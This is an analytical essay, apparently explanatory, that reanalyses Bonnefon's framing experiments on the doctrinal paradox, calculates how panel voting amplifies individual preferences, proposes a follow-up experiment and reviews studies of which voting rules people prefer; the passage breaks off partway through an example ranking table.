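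The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many people changed their minds. Bonnefon compared the two sets of verdicts with a sign test, which leaves out everyone who followed the same procedure both times and tests whether the switchers moved mostly in one direction. Its statistic is approximately the difference between the numbers of switchers in each direction, divided by the square root of their total. In the "and" experiment the difference was 16 per cent of 260, or about 42 people, and the statistic was 4.3. This implies roughly 90 switchers, of whom about 66 abandoned the premise-based verdict when the labels turned negative and about 24 adopted it. The "or" experiment also had roughly 90 switchers by this calculation, with about 60 moving in the direction of the average shift and 30 against it.

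Nearly two-thirds of the participants in each experiment stuck to one procedure. The average crossed the midpoint because most of the others moved in the same direction. Some people moved against the trend, which suggests that some switching is noise, since a person who finds two arguments about equally good may pick either one on a given day.

The table in the "or" experiment is the table from the "and" experiment with every yes and no swapped. With negative labels, it therefore expresses the same opinions as the "and" table in negative words. People who judged "incompetent or unmotivated" saw the same opinions of the employee as people who judged "competent and motivated", and answered the same question in its negated form. Bonnefon did not make this comparison.

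Each matching pair of wordings describes the same facts in different words. In one pair, 61 per cent of those who saw the opinions in positive words chose the premise-based verdict, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw them in negative words. In the other, 45 per cent chose it when the wording was "incompetent and unmotivated" and 43 per cent when it was "competent or motivated". Chance could easily produce differences of five and two points between samples of this size. The indices are also close, at +0.34 and +0.47 for one pair and −0.02 and −0.16 for the other.

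The comparison is imperfect because it is between different people, and one questionnaire in each pair came first and the other second. But it suggests that redescription alone had very little effect, unlike in the disease problem. Participants reacted to the change in what the experts thought of the employee. They favoured the premise-based procedure in the two conditions where its verdict was that he had both good qualities, but not in the two where its verdict was that he had neither.

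### From agreement to verdict

Bonnefon's title refers to framing effects in the "resolution" of the paradox, and he wanted to show that labels changed the verdict *because* they changed people's view of the procedures. He used a method for mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable carries the effect of another. For each person he calculated the change in verdict between the two questionnaires (with 1 for the premise-based verdict and 0 for the conclusion-based one) and the change in the index. He then fitted an equation of this form:

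change in verdict = *c* + *b* × (change in index) + *d* × (overall leaning)

If *b* is reliably above zero, people whose view of the procedures changed more also changed their verdict more, as mediation predicts. The constant *c* is the expected change in verdict for someone whose index did not change.

The standardised value of *b* was 0.54 in the "and" experiment and −0.36 in the "or" experiment, both far from zero. The minus sign presumably means that Bonnefon coded the verdicts the other way round in the "or" experiment, to match his percentages. In that experiment, *d* was also reliably different from zero, which Bonnefon took to mean that larger inconsistencies in people's preferences had increasingly larger effects on their verdicts. He concluded that the small changes in procedural preference "largely mediated" the swing in verdicts.

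The evidence for "largely" is thin. *Two-Condition Within-Participant Statistical Mediation Analysis* criticises the method for testing the components of a mediation model without estimating the indirect effect, the part of the total change that passes through the mediator. Bonnefon did not report *c*, but one can estimate the indirect effect roughly from his other figures. In the "and" experiment, each extra point on the index went with a 12 to 17 percentage point increase in the chance of choosing the premise-based verdict. The labels moved the average index by 0.36 points, so multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of four to six percentage points, about a third of the 16-point swing. A similar calculation for the "or" experiment gives six to eight of the 13 points.

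These estimates assume that people who agreed more with one argument did not generally agree more with the other. They are probably somewhat low, because single ratings on a five-point scale are imprecise, and measuring a mediator imprecisely shrinks its apparent effect. Even so, a good part of the swing may have come from people who chose a different verdict without finding either argument noticeably more or less convincing than before. People also rated their agreement before giving a verdict, but they may have decided on the verdict first, since each argument ended with the verdict it supported.

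Bonnefon then tested whether personal traits predicted who switched procedures. He reasoned that compassionate people might choose whichever procedure was more lenient, that people who care strongly about equal treatment might stick to one procedure, and that people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", might notice that the two tables were the same. Participants had completed scales for kindness, equity and need for cognition. None of the three scores correlated appreciably with the size of a person's framing effect.

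These null results deserve some weight, because a sample of 260 would usually detect a correlation of about 0.17 or more. But they don't rule out a link. Each person's framing effect here is a difference between differences of single ratings, which contains so much random error that its correlation with any trait would look smaller than it is. The results are consistent with the finding that philosophical training doesn't protect people from framing effects in the disease problem.

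### One order and no stakes

Every participant in both experiments saw the positive labels first. Bonnefon acknowledged in a footnote that he could not exclude an effect of this order, though he thought it unlikely. Both the labels and the participants' experience of the task changed between the first questionnaire and the second, so the design cannot separate their effects.

The usual remedy is to split the participants at random and give each half a different order. Liu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the answers to the first questionnaire then form an ordinary experiment on two separate groups, with no carry-over from an earlier round. The second answers add precision, and the combined estimate is right as long as the average carry-over is the same in both orders. Otherwise, it is off by half the difference.

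Liu and Zhang's worked example is also a framing experiment. In it, 453 people rated their support for government spending twice, once with the target described as "welfare" and once as "assistance to the poor". On a three-point scale, "welfare" lowered support by 0.289 (standard error 0.070) when Liu and Zhang used only the first answers, and by 0.278 (standard error 0.033) when they used both. Bonnefon's data don't allow a comparison of first answers, because everyone answered about positive labels first.

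The economist John List (2025) lists three assumptions behind a design of this kind in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*. (He is not Christian List, who calculated the odds of a doctrinal paradox.) People's answers must not drift with time, the effect of one treatment must not persist into the next, and nobody may drop out. Bonnefon analysed only people who returned a complete questionnaire. According to *Selecting a Within- or Between-Subject Design for Mediation*, causal conclusions from a mediation analysis like Bonnefon's also require that one treatment's effect not carry over into the next.

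Some order effects would have reduced the shift Bonnefon found, but it appeared anyway. List observes that people who see both versions of a problem generally behave more rationally than people who see only one, and participants who recognised the table could have repeated their earlier choice. A general drift towards one procedure, such as tired people preferring the simpler one, cannot explain the results, because on the second questionnaire people moved towards the conclusion-based procedure in the "and" experiment and towards the premise-based procedure in the "or" experiment.

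But the order of the two versions could explain these results without any effect of the labels. In both experiments, fewer people accepted the statement about the employee the second time. Acceptance fell from 61 to 45 per cent in the "and" experiment and from 57 to 44 per cent in the "or" experiment. The same falls would also occur if people tend to accept the first such statement they see and become more doubtful by the second, or if they like to vary their answers. Ruling this out would require a group that saw the negative version first.

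The 2007 study makes the order explanation less likely, because nobody in it answered twice. It found a 12-point gap between the coveted and the unwanted post, in the direction that Bonnefon's later account requires and about as large as the later swings in verdicts. The study used a different manipulation, however, so it does not exclude the order explanation.

A later paper, *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2016), offers some indirect support. Four hundred Americans recruited online read six stories about ten-member committees that disagreed about the arguments for some conclusion. They said whether each committee should adopt the conclusion that followed from the majority's views or declare itself undecided. In three stories the conclusion would harm a particular person, for instance by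 banning a footballer for three games. In the other three it would not, as when a government considers stocking up on flu medicine. Participants favoured adopting the conclusion 68 per cent of the time when it would harm nobody and 59 per cent of the time when it would harm somebody.

The researchers also added a sentence to some versions that reminded participants of the consequences, or told them that every committee member would have to defend the decision or share the blame for a mistake. These sentences had no significant effect. Participants were not choosing between the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures, and a story about football differs from one about flu in more than the harm. Still, the results resemble Bonnefon's, with a modest effect of what happens to the person and little or no effect of changes that do not alter the outcome.

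Participants had nothing at stake in any of Bonnefon's experiments. The employee was imaginary, and participants in the 2009 paper were not paid for their answers. They also had not cast any of the votes in the table. A member of a real panel has an opinion about the employee and can usually see which procedure favours it. Evaluators 2 and 7, who think him both competent and motivated, have an obvious reason to prefer the premise-based procedure, and evaluator 4 has an obvious reason to oppose it.

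Participants may not have had a view about the procedures in the abstract. While testing materials, Bonnefon noticed that many people could not properly apply the premise-based procedure when asked to. Participants in the experiments did not have to apply it, because each argument came with its conclusion worked out. The ratings therefore measure how convincing people found an argument together with its result.

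The order in which the procedures are presented may also matter. In 2007, the conclusion-based procedure always came first, and participants leaned slightly towards it on average. In the later experiments, Bonnefon's text gives the premise-based argument first, and participants leaned slightly towards that procedure, with an average index over both sets of labels of about +0.16 in each experiment. A fixed order cannot create a difference between the two sets of labels, but it leaves the underlying preference uncertain. These experiments give no solid evidence that people favour one procedure when labels and consequences are neutral.

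### From individuals to panels

A shift from 61 to 45 per cent means that about one person in six changes sides on balance. The consequences for a group can be much larger. Suppose that the members of a panel vote on which procedure to use, that each favours the premise-based one with probability *p*, and that they choose independently of one another. For an odd number of members *n*, the probability that a majority backs the premise-based procedure is the sum of the probabilities of every possible majority:

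P(majority) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* members out of *n*. For a panel of seven and *p* = 0.61, the terms for four, five, six and seven supporters are 0.287, 0.270, 0.141 and 0.031, which add up to 0.73. With *p* = 0.45 the total is 0.39. The table gives the results for all four conditions.

| Group size | Competent and motivated | Incompetent and unmotivated | Competent or motivated | Incompetent or unmotivated |
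|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 45% | 43% | 56% |
| 3 | 66% | 43% | 40% | 59% |
| 7 | 73% | 39% | 35% | 63% |
| 101 | 99% | 16% | 8% | 89% |

In the "and" experiment, the 16-point gap between individuals becomes a 34-point gap between panels of seven and an 83-point gap between groups of 101. Bonnefon remarked that a small individual effect can "snowball" into a clear reversal, referring to the step from ratings to verdicts. Majority voting on the procedure would add another step at which the effect could grow.

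The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe such theorems as showing that, in suitable circumstances, many people deciding together do better than one. The majority in a large jury of better-than-chance members is almost certainly right. Here no procedure is the right answer, and majority voting magnifies any effect the labels have on individual preferences. Near an even split, raising each member's probability of supporting a procedure by one percentage point raises the chance of a majority for it by about two points in a panel of seven and about eight in a group of 101. The multiplier grows roughly with the square root of group size.

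The same sensitivity makes the figures for large groups uncertain. If the true value is 51 per cent rather than 45, which is consistent with the sample, a group of 101 would back the premise-based procedure 58 per cent of the time under negative labels. If it is 39 per cent, the group would do so about 1 per cent of the time. For a panel of seven, the corresponding figures are 52 and 27 per cent.

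Amplification also depends on individuals' initial preferences. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found no general pattern in experiments comparing the bias of groups with that of their members. Their theoretical analysis showed that the result depends on the size of the group, the members' initial judgments, the size and type of the bias and, above all, how the group reaches its decision. Bonnefon's percentages lie on either side of one half, where majority voting magnifies a difference most. If the labels had moved individual support from 90 to 74 per cent, also a 16-point shift, the chance of a majority for the premise-based procedure on a panel of seven would have fallen from nearly 100 to 92 per cent, half the shift among individuals. With Bonnefon's percentages, a panel of seven that required unanimity would adopt the premise-based procedure 3 per cent of the time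 under positive labels and less than 1 per cent under negative ones, so the labels would hardly matter.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because panel members talk, defer to a chair and hear the same arguments for each procedure. If everybody followed the most senior person in half of all groups and chose for themselves in the other half, a group of 101 would back the premise-based procedure 80 per cent of the time under positive labels and 30 per cent under negative ones. With independent choices in every group, the figures would be 99 and 16 per cent. If everybody always followed one person, the gap between the labels would go back to 16 points. Jury theory has the same weakness. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List call the classical model's conclusion that large juries are almost certain to be right "seemingly unrealistic".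 They trace it to the assumption that jurors' votes have no common cause later than the true state of affairs, but jurors at the same trial all see the same evidence, which is such a cause.

Bonnefon's 61 and 45 per cent are averages over acquaintances of psychology students, and a particular firm or court may differ because it has its own customs. If 75 per cent of members favour the premise-based procedure under positive labels and 59 per cent under negative ones, a group of 101 will almost always choose it under either set of labels. Relabelling can change which procedure a large group chooses only if it moves support within the group across 50 per cent, and it can change the verdict on the employee only if the two procedures give different results.

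## What the reversal shows about people's preferences

Bonnefon's participants leaned towards one procedure when the wording was "competent and motivated" but not when it was "incompetent and unmotivated". They may have had no settled preference and formed one from the wording, which is roughly how Bonnefon interpreted his 2007 results. But a steady preference about something other than the procedure could also explain the switch. In his papers, Bonnefon suggested that people may react automatically to the wording, want to be lenient towards the person judged, or be trying to avoid one type of mistake.

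### False positives and false negatives

The idea about mistakes came from a reviewer of the 2009 paper and builds on an analysis by Christian List. It assumes that there is a fact about the employee that the experts can get wrong. A panel makes a false positive when it accepts a false statement, and a false negative when it rejects a true one.

For a statement like "competent and motivated", the premise-based procedure makes more false positives and fewer false negatives than the conclusion-based procedure. The conclusion-based procedure accepts the statement only if at least four of the seven experts accept both elements. Those four are also a majority for each element, so the premise-based procedure must accept the statement too. But the premise-based procedure can also combine a majority for competence with a different majority for motivation, so it accepts the statement at least as often,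 whether or not it is true.

With "competent or motivated" the relation is reversed. Experts who find the employee competent also accept that he is competent or motivated, so the conclusion-based procedure leads to acceptance whenever the premise-based one does, and sometimes when the premise-based one leads to rejection.

This argument uses no probabilities. Miyashita (2017) points out in *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises* that it holds however closely the experts' mistakes are correlated. Miyashita also proved that, if no single voter has a veto, only "and" and "or" statements give one procedure a fixed bias relative to the other. If the conclusion instead requires any two of three elements, either procedure may accept when the other rejects.

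The size of the difference depends on a probability model. Suppose that each of seven experts judges each element correctly with probability 0.7, and that all their errors are independent. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) gives general formulas for this case. The probability that at least four of the seven judge a given element correctly is 0.227 + 0.318 + 0.247 + 0.082 = 0.874.

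If the employee is competent and motivated, the premise-based procedure accepts the statement when both majorities are right. This has probability 0.874² = 0.764, so the procedure gives a false negative about 24 per cent of the time. A single expert accepts both elements with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The conclusion-based procedure needs at least four experts to do so, which has probability 0.478, so it wrongly rejects the statement about 52 per cent of the time.

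If the employee is competent but unmotivated, the premise-based procedure accepts the statement when the majority is right about competence and wrong about motivation. That happens with probability 0.874 × 0.126, or about 11 per cent. A single expert accepts both elements with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the probability that at least four of the seven do so is about 4 per cent. The same calculations, with yes and no exchanged, give the figures for "or".

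| Statement | Truth about the employee | Mistake | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and motivated | Has both qualities | False negative | 24% | 52% |
| Competent and motivated | Has one quality | False positive | 11% | 4% |
| Competent or motivated | Has one quality | False negative | 11% | 4% |
| Competent or motivated | Has neither quality | False positive | 24% | 52% |

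Bonnefon's explanation also assumes that wrongly excluding a person seems worse than wrongly including one when the question is whether someone is competent, and that the reverse holds when the question is whether someone is incompetent. People with these concerns should prefer the premise-based procedure for "competent and motivated" and "incompetent or unmotivated", and the conclusion-based one for the other two statements. The choices in his experiments leaned this way in all four cases. He cited earlier experiments in which the goal of avoiding one type of error affected everyday reasoning, but he did not measure which mistake participants feared in either 2009 experiment.

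### Choosing a procedure with the votes in view

Someone choosing a procedure before the vote needs a strong dislike of false positives to prefer the conclusion-based one for an "and" statement. Alabert and Farré proved that, in their model, the premise-based procedure has a lower sum of false positive and false negative rates for every odd panel size and every level of competence above one half. They take the false positive rate from the harder case, in which an employee has just one of the qualities. On that measure, the conclusion-based procedure is better in the seven-expert example only if a false positive counts at least about four times as much as a false negative.

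Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, reached a similar result for a panel of 11 whose members judge each element correctly with probability 0.7. The premise-based procedure did best even when wrongly accepting the conclusion was counted as twice as bad as wrongly rejecting it. It did worse than the alternatives in small groups whose members were barely better than chance, because majorities then form too easily by chance.

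Bonnefon's participants, by contrast, could see the votes and the result each procedure would give. Hartmann and colleagues also model an outside decision-maker like this, who begins with a prior belief and treats the panel's opinions as evidence. Suppose this person initially thinks the employee is as likely to be competent as not. The three votes against competence cancel out three of the four votes for it, and the remaining vote raises the probability of competence to 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.7 for motivation, so the probability that he has both qualities is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

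The votes make the two verdicts almost equally likely to be right. (The probability that he is both competent and motivated would be 0.36 if the experts were right 60 per cent of the time, and 0.64 if they were right 80 per cent of the time.) A small extra consideration can therefore settle the matter. Someone who thinks it 5 per cent worse to deny a good employee's qualities than to credit a mediocre one with them should conclude that he is competent and motivated. With negative labels, the probability that he is both incompetent and unmotivated is also 0.49, so the same person should decline to say that he is. This person follows a different procedure on each questionnaire, but their beliefs and values are consistent throughout.

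People can behave in this way without knowing the procedures' error rates. In a doctrinal paradox the two procedures give opposite verdicts by definition, so a person can avoid a false positive by choosing the procedure that rejects the statement, or a false negative by choosing the one that accepts it. Bonnefon suggested in 2011 that people may have "some intuitive grasp" of the properties of the procedures they use, but his data cannot show this, since a participant who looked only at the verdicts would have made the same choices.

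There is some reason to doubt that people have such a grasp, because many of Bonnefon's pilot subjects seemed unable to apply the premise-based procedure. He wrote that how well people understand doctrinal paradoxes is still largely unknown.

Lay people also seem to have trouble with the multiplication that makes the error rates differ. In four studies for a University of Chicago dissertation, Irvine found that very few participants naturally multiplied the probabilities of a legal claim's elements to judge the whole claim. In one study, participants responded to the strength of the evidence but gave equivalent answers to cases with two elements and cases with four. Someone who reasons this way will not see why a panel of fairly good judges so often misses an employee who has both qualities.

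### Two employees, each described in two ways

The tables in Bonnefon's two experiments mirror each other, so his four questionnaires describe only two employees, one whom most experts rate well on each quality and one whom most rate badly. Sorting his published figures by verdict instead of by procedure shows a pattern he did not report.

| Experts' opinions | Question | Verdict in the employee's favour | Procedure that gives it | Participants who chose it |
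|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 find him competent, 4 of 7 motivated | Competent and motivated? | Yes | Premise-based | 61% |
| 4 of 7 find him competent, 4 of 7 motivated | Incompetent or unmotivated? | No | Premise-based | 56% |
| 3 of 7 find him competent, 3 of 7 motivated | Competent or motivated? | Yes | Conclusion-based | 57% |
| 3 of 7 find him competent, 3 of 7 motivated | Incompetent and unmotivated? | No | Conclusion-based | 55% |

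In every row, between 55 and 61 per cent of participants chose the verdict that was better for the employee. This modest preference for favourable verdicts held in both experiments, even though the labels moved people towards different procedures in each.

Averaging over the labels separates a preference for a procedure from a preference for an outcome. In the "and" experiment, participants chose the premise-based verdict 53 per cent of the time and the favourable verdict 58 per cent. In the "or" experiment, the figures were just under 50 and just under 57 per cent. As a group, participants had little or no preference between the procedures and a small preference for the favourable outcome.

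The recount adds no evidence for an effect of the labels. In each experiment the labels reversed which procedure favoured the employee, so the shift between procedures and the leaning towards favourable verdicts are the same quantity. For example, the 16-point shift in the "and" experiment equals 61 + 55 − 100. Of the individual percentages, only the 61 and the 57 differ reliably from an even split.

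The ratings of the two arguments are less uniform than the verdicts. Participants leaned modestly towards the argument that favoured the employee when most experts thought well of him, but barely at all when most thought badly of him.

The averages also held steady even though most individuals' verdicts did not. Nearly two-thirds of participants followed the same procedure on both questionnaires, so they must have given one favourable and one unfavourable verdict. If each person's two answers had been unrelated, only about half would have done so. Some people therefore do seem to care about the procedure, or at least about giving the same argument the same answer twice, while the labels changed the answers of a minority.

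The fixed order of the questionnaires could also have produced all four percentages, and the two experiments had different participants. In addition, "incompetent" may not mean "not competent". Bonnefon's questionnaire explained "competent" as knowing one's job well, and an expert might say that a merely adequate employee does not. If so, four votes for "incompetent" reflect worse on the employee than four votes against "competent", and the paired questionnaires do not describe quite the same employee.

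### Automatic reactions to words

People exposed to negative words did not favour the same procedure in both experiments. This rules out one version of the automatic explanation, in which such words make people favour a particular procedure, perhaps by making them more cautious.

Another explanation fits all four questionnaires. People may be quick to agree with a kind statement and reluctant to agree with an unkind one, without thinking about what happens to the employee. This would produce a majority of favourable verdicts in every row of the table, just as leniency would.

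The 2007 study is evidence that wording is not the whole explanation. Its labels, such as "young" and "trilingual", stayed the same whether the new post was coveted or unwanted. Participants did not have to agree to anything unkind, yet they favoured the premise-based procedure more when it would give the employee a coveted post. The story's wording also conveyed whether the post was desirable, but that detail changes how the verdict affects the employee.

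However, an automatic response need not be a response to words alone. People might give an answer that favours the employee or avoids an error either on reflex or after weighing the consequences. In discussing his error explanation, Bonnefon left open whether participants pursued a goal of their own or merely responded as if they had one.

His personality measures do not help decide this. He found it worrying that people who enjoy hard thinking were no less susceptible, since this might mean the response is automatic. But if people favour lenient verdicts for a reason, thinking harder gives them no cause to stop. A stable opinion also seems to offer little protection, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that framing and order effects were no smaller among participants who reported having one on the issues before the experiment.

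### Why leniency and error avoidance look alike

Bonnefon first explained his results by leniency. His 2007 paper cited research on mock juries suggesting that jurors without a clear majority tend to avoid convicting. He expected people facing a doctrinal paradox to likewise choose the procedure with the milder outcome. In these experiments, leniency is hard to tell apart from the later error explanation, although the latter looks more sophisticated.

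The reason is an assumption about which mistakes people fear. It says they fear failing to recognise the employee's good qualities when the labels are positive, and attributing to him bad qualities he does not have when the labels are negative. Both mistakes wrong the employee, so the assumption amounts to saying that people most want to avoid wronging him, which is leniency limited to cases of doubt. A doctrinal paradox on a seven-person panel, with a margin of one vote on each element, is always such a case.

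A third belief would have the same effect without any concern for the employee. Suppose participants assume that most employees are competent and most are motivated, say 60 per cent in each case. The votes then make it about 60 per cent likely that the first employee in the table has both good qualities, but only 37 per cent likely that the second has both bad ones. Someone who simply wanted to be right would choose the favourable verdict for both. Bonnefon's questionnaires gave no information about the firm's other employees, so participants had to supply their own assumptions. (The question itself might affect these, since a person who asks whether someone is incompetent may seem to have a reason for asking.)

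The 2016 experiment by Awad and colleagues gives a little evidence on the difference. Its participants were less willing to adopt the majority's conclusion when it would harm a particular person. The paper mentions two possible causes, a concern to avoid unfair false alarms and the emotional pull of an identifiable victim, without establishing which is responsible. Participants were also more willing to follow a nine-to-one majority than a six-to-four majority. This makes sense for anyone who worries about mistakes, because a lopsided vote is stronger evidence.

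But a fear of wrongly harming someone should fade as a mistake becomes less likely, and the effect of harm did not detectably depend on the size of the majority. That fits a plain reluctance to hurt people somewhat better. The evidence is weak, because Awad and colleagues attributed the effect of the margin to a small minority being easier to overrule, not to a mistake being less likely. Also, the alternative to the majority's conclusion was to declare the committee undecided, not to reach the opposite verdict.

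### An experiment that could separate them

To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to break the link between a kind word, a good outcome for the employee and the costlier mistake. One way is to keep Bonnefon's table and the question "competent and motivated?" but change what hangs on the answer. Each participant would read one of three stories:

- *Promotion.* The employee wants the post. If the panel wrongly passes him over, he loses a rare chance, but if it wrongly appoints him, he can return to his old job.
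- *Intensive care.* The employee wants a post on a hospital ward. An unsuitable appointee would endanger patients, but a suitable candidate who misses out can soon apply again.
- *Remote clinic.* The employee dreads the post. If the panel wrongly decides that he is unsuitable, the clinic will close, but if it wrongly sends him, he can come home within a week.

The conclusion-based verdict would keep him out of the post in every story, and the premise-based verdict would put him in it. The explanations predict different choices:

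| Story | Reaction to kind words | Leniency towards the employee | Avoiding the costlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Premise-based | Premise-based | Premise-based |
| Intensive care | Premise-based | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
| Remote clinic | Premise-based | Conclusion-based | Premise-based |

People probably combine these motives, so the percentages would not fit one column exactly. If support for the premise-based verdict fell only in the intensive care story, participants would be weighing errors, whereas a fall only in the remote clinic story would mean they were favouring the employee. The researcher would need about 230 people per story to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference between two stories.

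The researcher could also tell everyone that half of the firm's employees are competent and half are motivated, which would remove the assumption about typical employees. A practice table would show who can apply both procedures. Another group could choose a procedure before seeing any votes. People who understand how the procedures differ could still pick the one that suits their aims, but people who infer their preference from the verdict would have no verdict to use. Finally, the researcher could randomly assign a quarter of another sample to answer each of Bonnefon's four questionnaires first, which would make the comparison of matched wordings sound.

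### Who could exploit the effect

Bonnefon thought the difference between deliberate and automatic responses mattered because of manipulation. If framing makes a procedure more or less acceptable, someone who controls the framing may be able to push through the procedure that serves their agenda. People who respond deliberately could stick to the procedure that serves their goals, however the problem is framed. Bonnefon hoped that behavioural science would help to protect people who respond automatically and could not do this.

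A manipulator could not easily use Bonnefon's relabelling, because a chair cannot turn four experts who called someone competent into four who called him incompetent. The chair can only choose between equivalent descriptions, such as "competent and motivated" and "not incompetent or unmotivated". His matched questionnaires give no evidence that this choice matters, but the margin of error on each comparison is about nine points, so a real effect of about ten points remains possible.

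A chair might do better by changing what people believe about the consequences, since the coveted post influenced participants in 2007. Just emphasising the consequences may not be enough, since reminders of them had no significant effect in the experiment by Awad and colleagues.

The simplest way to manipulate the verdict requires no framing. Anyone who knows the votes before the panel has chosen a procedure can argue for the one that gives the verdict they want. Panel members who favour a lenient verdict may do the same without intending to manipulate. Fixing the procedure in advance makes this harder but not impossible. When a candidate must be both competent and motivated, the premise-based procedure never gives them a worse result than the conclusion-based one. A member who knows this can still favour candidates in general by arguing for the premise-based procedure before seeing any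 votes.

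## Other evidence on which procedures people prefer

Settling on a procedure before the vote works best if people can judge it without seeing its results, but Bonnefon's participants always saw the results. Other researchers have studied procedural preferences without relabelling anything, and some hid the results or let participants win or lose real money.

### Choosing a rule before knowing one's interests

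Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, asked each member of five-person groups how many votes, from one to five, a proposal should need to pass. The proposal would earn some members money and cost others money. Participants knew the possible gains and losses and their probabilities, but not which they would get. The experimenters then picked one member's answer at random as the threshold, told each member their own gain or loss, and held the vote. Participants suggested thresholds for 21 different sets of gains and losses and voted on three.

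The best threshold for the group depends on how much the winners gain compared with how much the losers lose. Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, an earlier version of the paper, give an example in which each member gains €2 with probability two-thirds and loses €5 with probability one-third. If *a* of the five members gain, *G* is the average gain and *L* the average loss, the proposal benefits the group as a whole when

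*a* × *G* > (5 − *a*) × *L*, or equivalently *a* > 5*L* / (*G* + *L*)

Here 5*L* / (*G* + *L*) is 25/7, or about 3.6, so the proposal should need four votes. With only three winners, the winners would gain €6 in total and the losers would lose €10. This happens about a third of the time, and simple majority would still pass the proposal. The group's expected gain is therefore about €0.99 under simple majority, compared with €2.30 under the four-vote rule.

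The formula does not include the probabilities of winning and losing. If losses become more likely, more members will usually vote against the proposal, so the vote count already reflects the change and the threshold can stay the same.

Participants understood the main principle, since they asked for more votes when the losers had more at stake. But they adjusted too little on average, and fewer than half of their suggestions were optimal. If everybody had then voted honestly, their rules would have achieved 63 per cent of the possible gains, which is better than applying simple majority every time. A few participants caused a large part of the loss, sometimes by protecting the side that had less at stake.

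Participants also preferred a higher vote threshold when a loss became more likely, although the probability of a loss does not affect which threshold is best. This is not strictly a framing effect, because the probabilities are part of the problem's content, but it shows that preferences over voting rules can change in response to an irrelevant feature.

People did not favour majority rule for its own sake either. In the 2017 version, only 4 per cent of the 130 participants suggested simple majority more than half the time. But 73 per cent never suggested a rule that would let a single member decide the outcome, although such a rule was best in a third of the tasks. Engelmann and colleagues described this as a bias towards balanced rules that left minorities underprotected. By 2020 they had concluded that participants both overprotected and underprotected minorities, and had no clear bias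 towards simple majority. The two descriptions are compatible, since a person who avoids extreme rules will choose rules nearer the middle even without valuing majority rule.

People in real groups often know their own interests when they argue about the rules, and this seems to affect which rules they choose. Grüner and colleagues cite experiments by Weber and by Hoffmann and Renes in which people generally chose differently once they knew their interests. They also cite an experiment by Engelmann and Grüner in which some people who knew their interests chose rules that did not favour them, apparently because they cared about the group's total gain.

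### Combining other people's rankings

People who cannot choose the best rule may still have firm views on what a good collective decision looks like. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) tested this by asking 405 Swiss students to choose outcomes for other people, then working out which rule best matched each student's choices.

In the main part of the experiment, the students made decisions for groups of five online workers. Each worker would earn $15 for doing one of five tasks, such as labelling images or sorting film reviews. A student saw how the five workers ranked three ways of sharing out the tasks, and picked one of the three. Abstract symbols stood for the options, so students could not favour tasks they liked. One student in four made one decision for a real group, without knowing which decision it was.

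Most of the rules the economists considered were scoring rules. With three options, such a rule can award one point for a first place, *s* points for a second place and no points for a last place. The value of *s* is 0 under plurality voting, ½ under the Borda count and 1 under antiplurality, which picks the option with the fewest last places. The larger *s* is, the more the rule favours compromise.

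In one case, two workers ranked the options A, B, C and the other three ranked them C, B, A. Under a scoring rule that gives one point for first place, *s* for second and none for last, C has three points and B has 5*s*, so B wins only if *s* is above 0.6. B was nobody's first or last choice and lost to C by three votes to two, but 61 per cent of students chose it. When four workers ranked the options C, B, A and one ranked them A, B, C, B would win only if *s* was above 0.8, and 29 per cent of students still chose it.

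Each student solved 17 problems of this kind. About 62 per cent made choices that best fitted a rule with *s* above ½, fewer than 5 per cent best fitted Condorcet's rule of pairwise majority, and about 1 per cent best fitted plurality. The choices of 42 per cent of the students matched their best-fitting rule perfectly, and the average student made apparently random departures from it in fewer than two of the 17 problems.

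This preference for compromise also appears outside student samples. Ambuehl and Bernheim ran a shorter version with 805 Americans and 712 Swedes, who decided on other people's behalf which of four charities would receive a donation. Results in the two countries were nearly identical and resembled the students'. About 80 per cent also said that a candidate whom most citizens would accept but nobody loves represents the will of the people better than one whom citizens either love or hate.

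### Whether a person's rule stays the same

Ambuehl and Bernheim also tested whether the students applied the same rule to a different subject, by having them direct a donation of 30 francs to one of the five largest Swiss political parties on behalf of five citizens. Symbols again hid which party was which. The students leaned less towards compromise when choosing between parties. The share who followed a rule with *s* above ½ fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share whose choices fitted plurality or Condorcet's rule rose by about six.

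Differences between students carried over from work to politics, however. The rule that best described a student's choices about work predicted their political choices with an accuracy of 0.76, where random choices would score 0.33. Rules shuffled at random among the students scored 0.65. Most of the predictive power therefore came from tendencies that nearly all the students shared, but using each student's own rule added 0.11.

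Students may choose different rules for work and politics partly because of their beliefs about how strongly people feel. Ambuehl and Bernheim asked students how much money workers would want for doing their first-, second- and third-ranked tasks, and how much citizens would pay to bring about or prevent each donation. It makes sense to avoid giving anyone their last choice if the gap between second and third place is much larger than the gap between first and second. Students whose beliefs differed more between work and politics also tended to change their rule more. But a student's rule for work predicted their rule for politics, while their beliefs about work did not predict their beliefs about politics. Something other than these beliefs must therefore have stayed stable, plausibly an aversion to giving anyone their last choice.

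Ambuehl and Bernheim emphasise stability more in the 2024 revision of their paper, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, than in the 2021 version. The 2021 abstract mentions only that they asked whether people's rules are stable, while the 2024 abstract describes the principles as stable across subjects and countries. The 2021 figures support this for the general leaning towards compromise and, less strongly, for each individual's exact rule.

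A further test shows how a stable principle can produce choices that look inconsistent. In one problem, the workers' rankings were as follows:

| Worker | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, C, B |
| 3, 4 and 5 | B, A, C |

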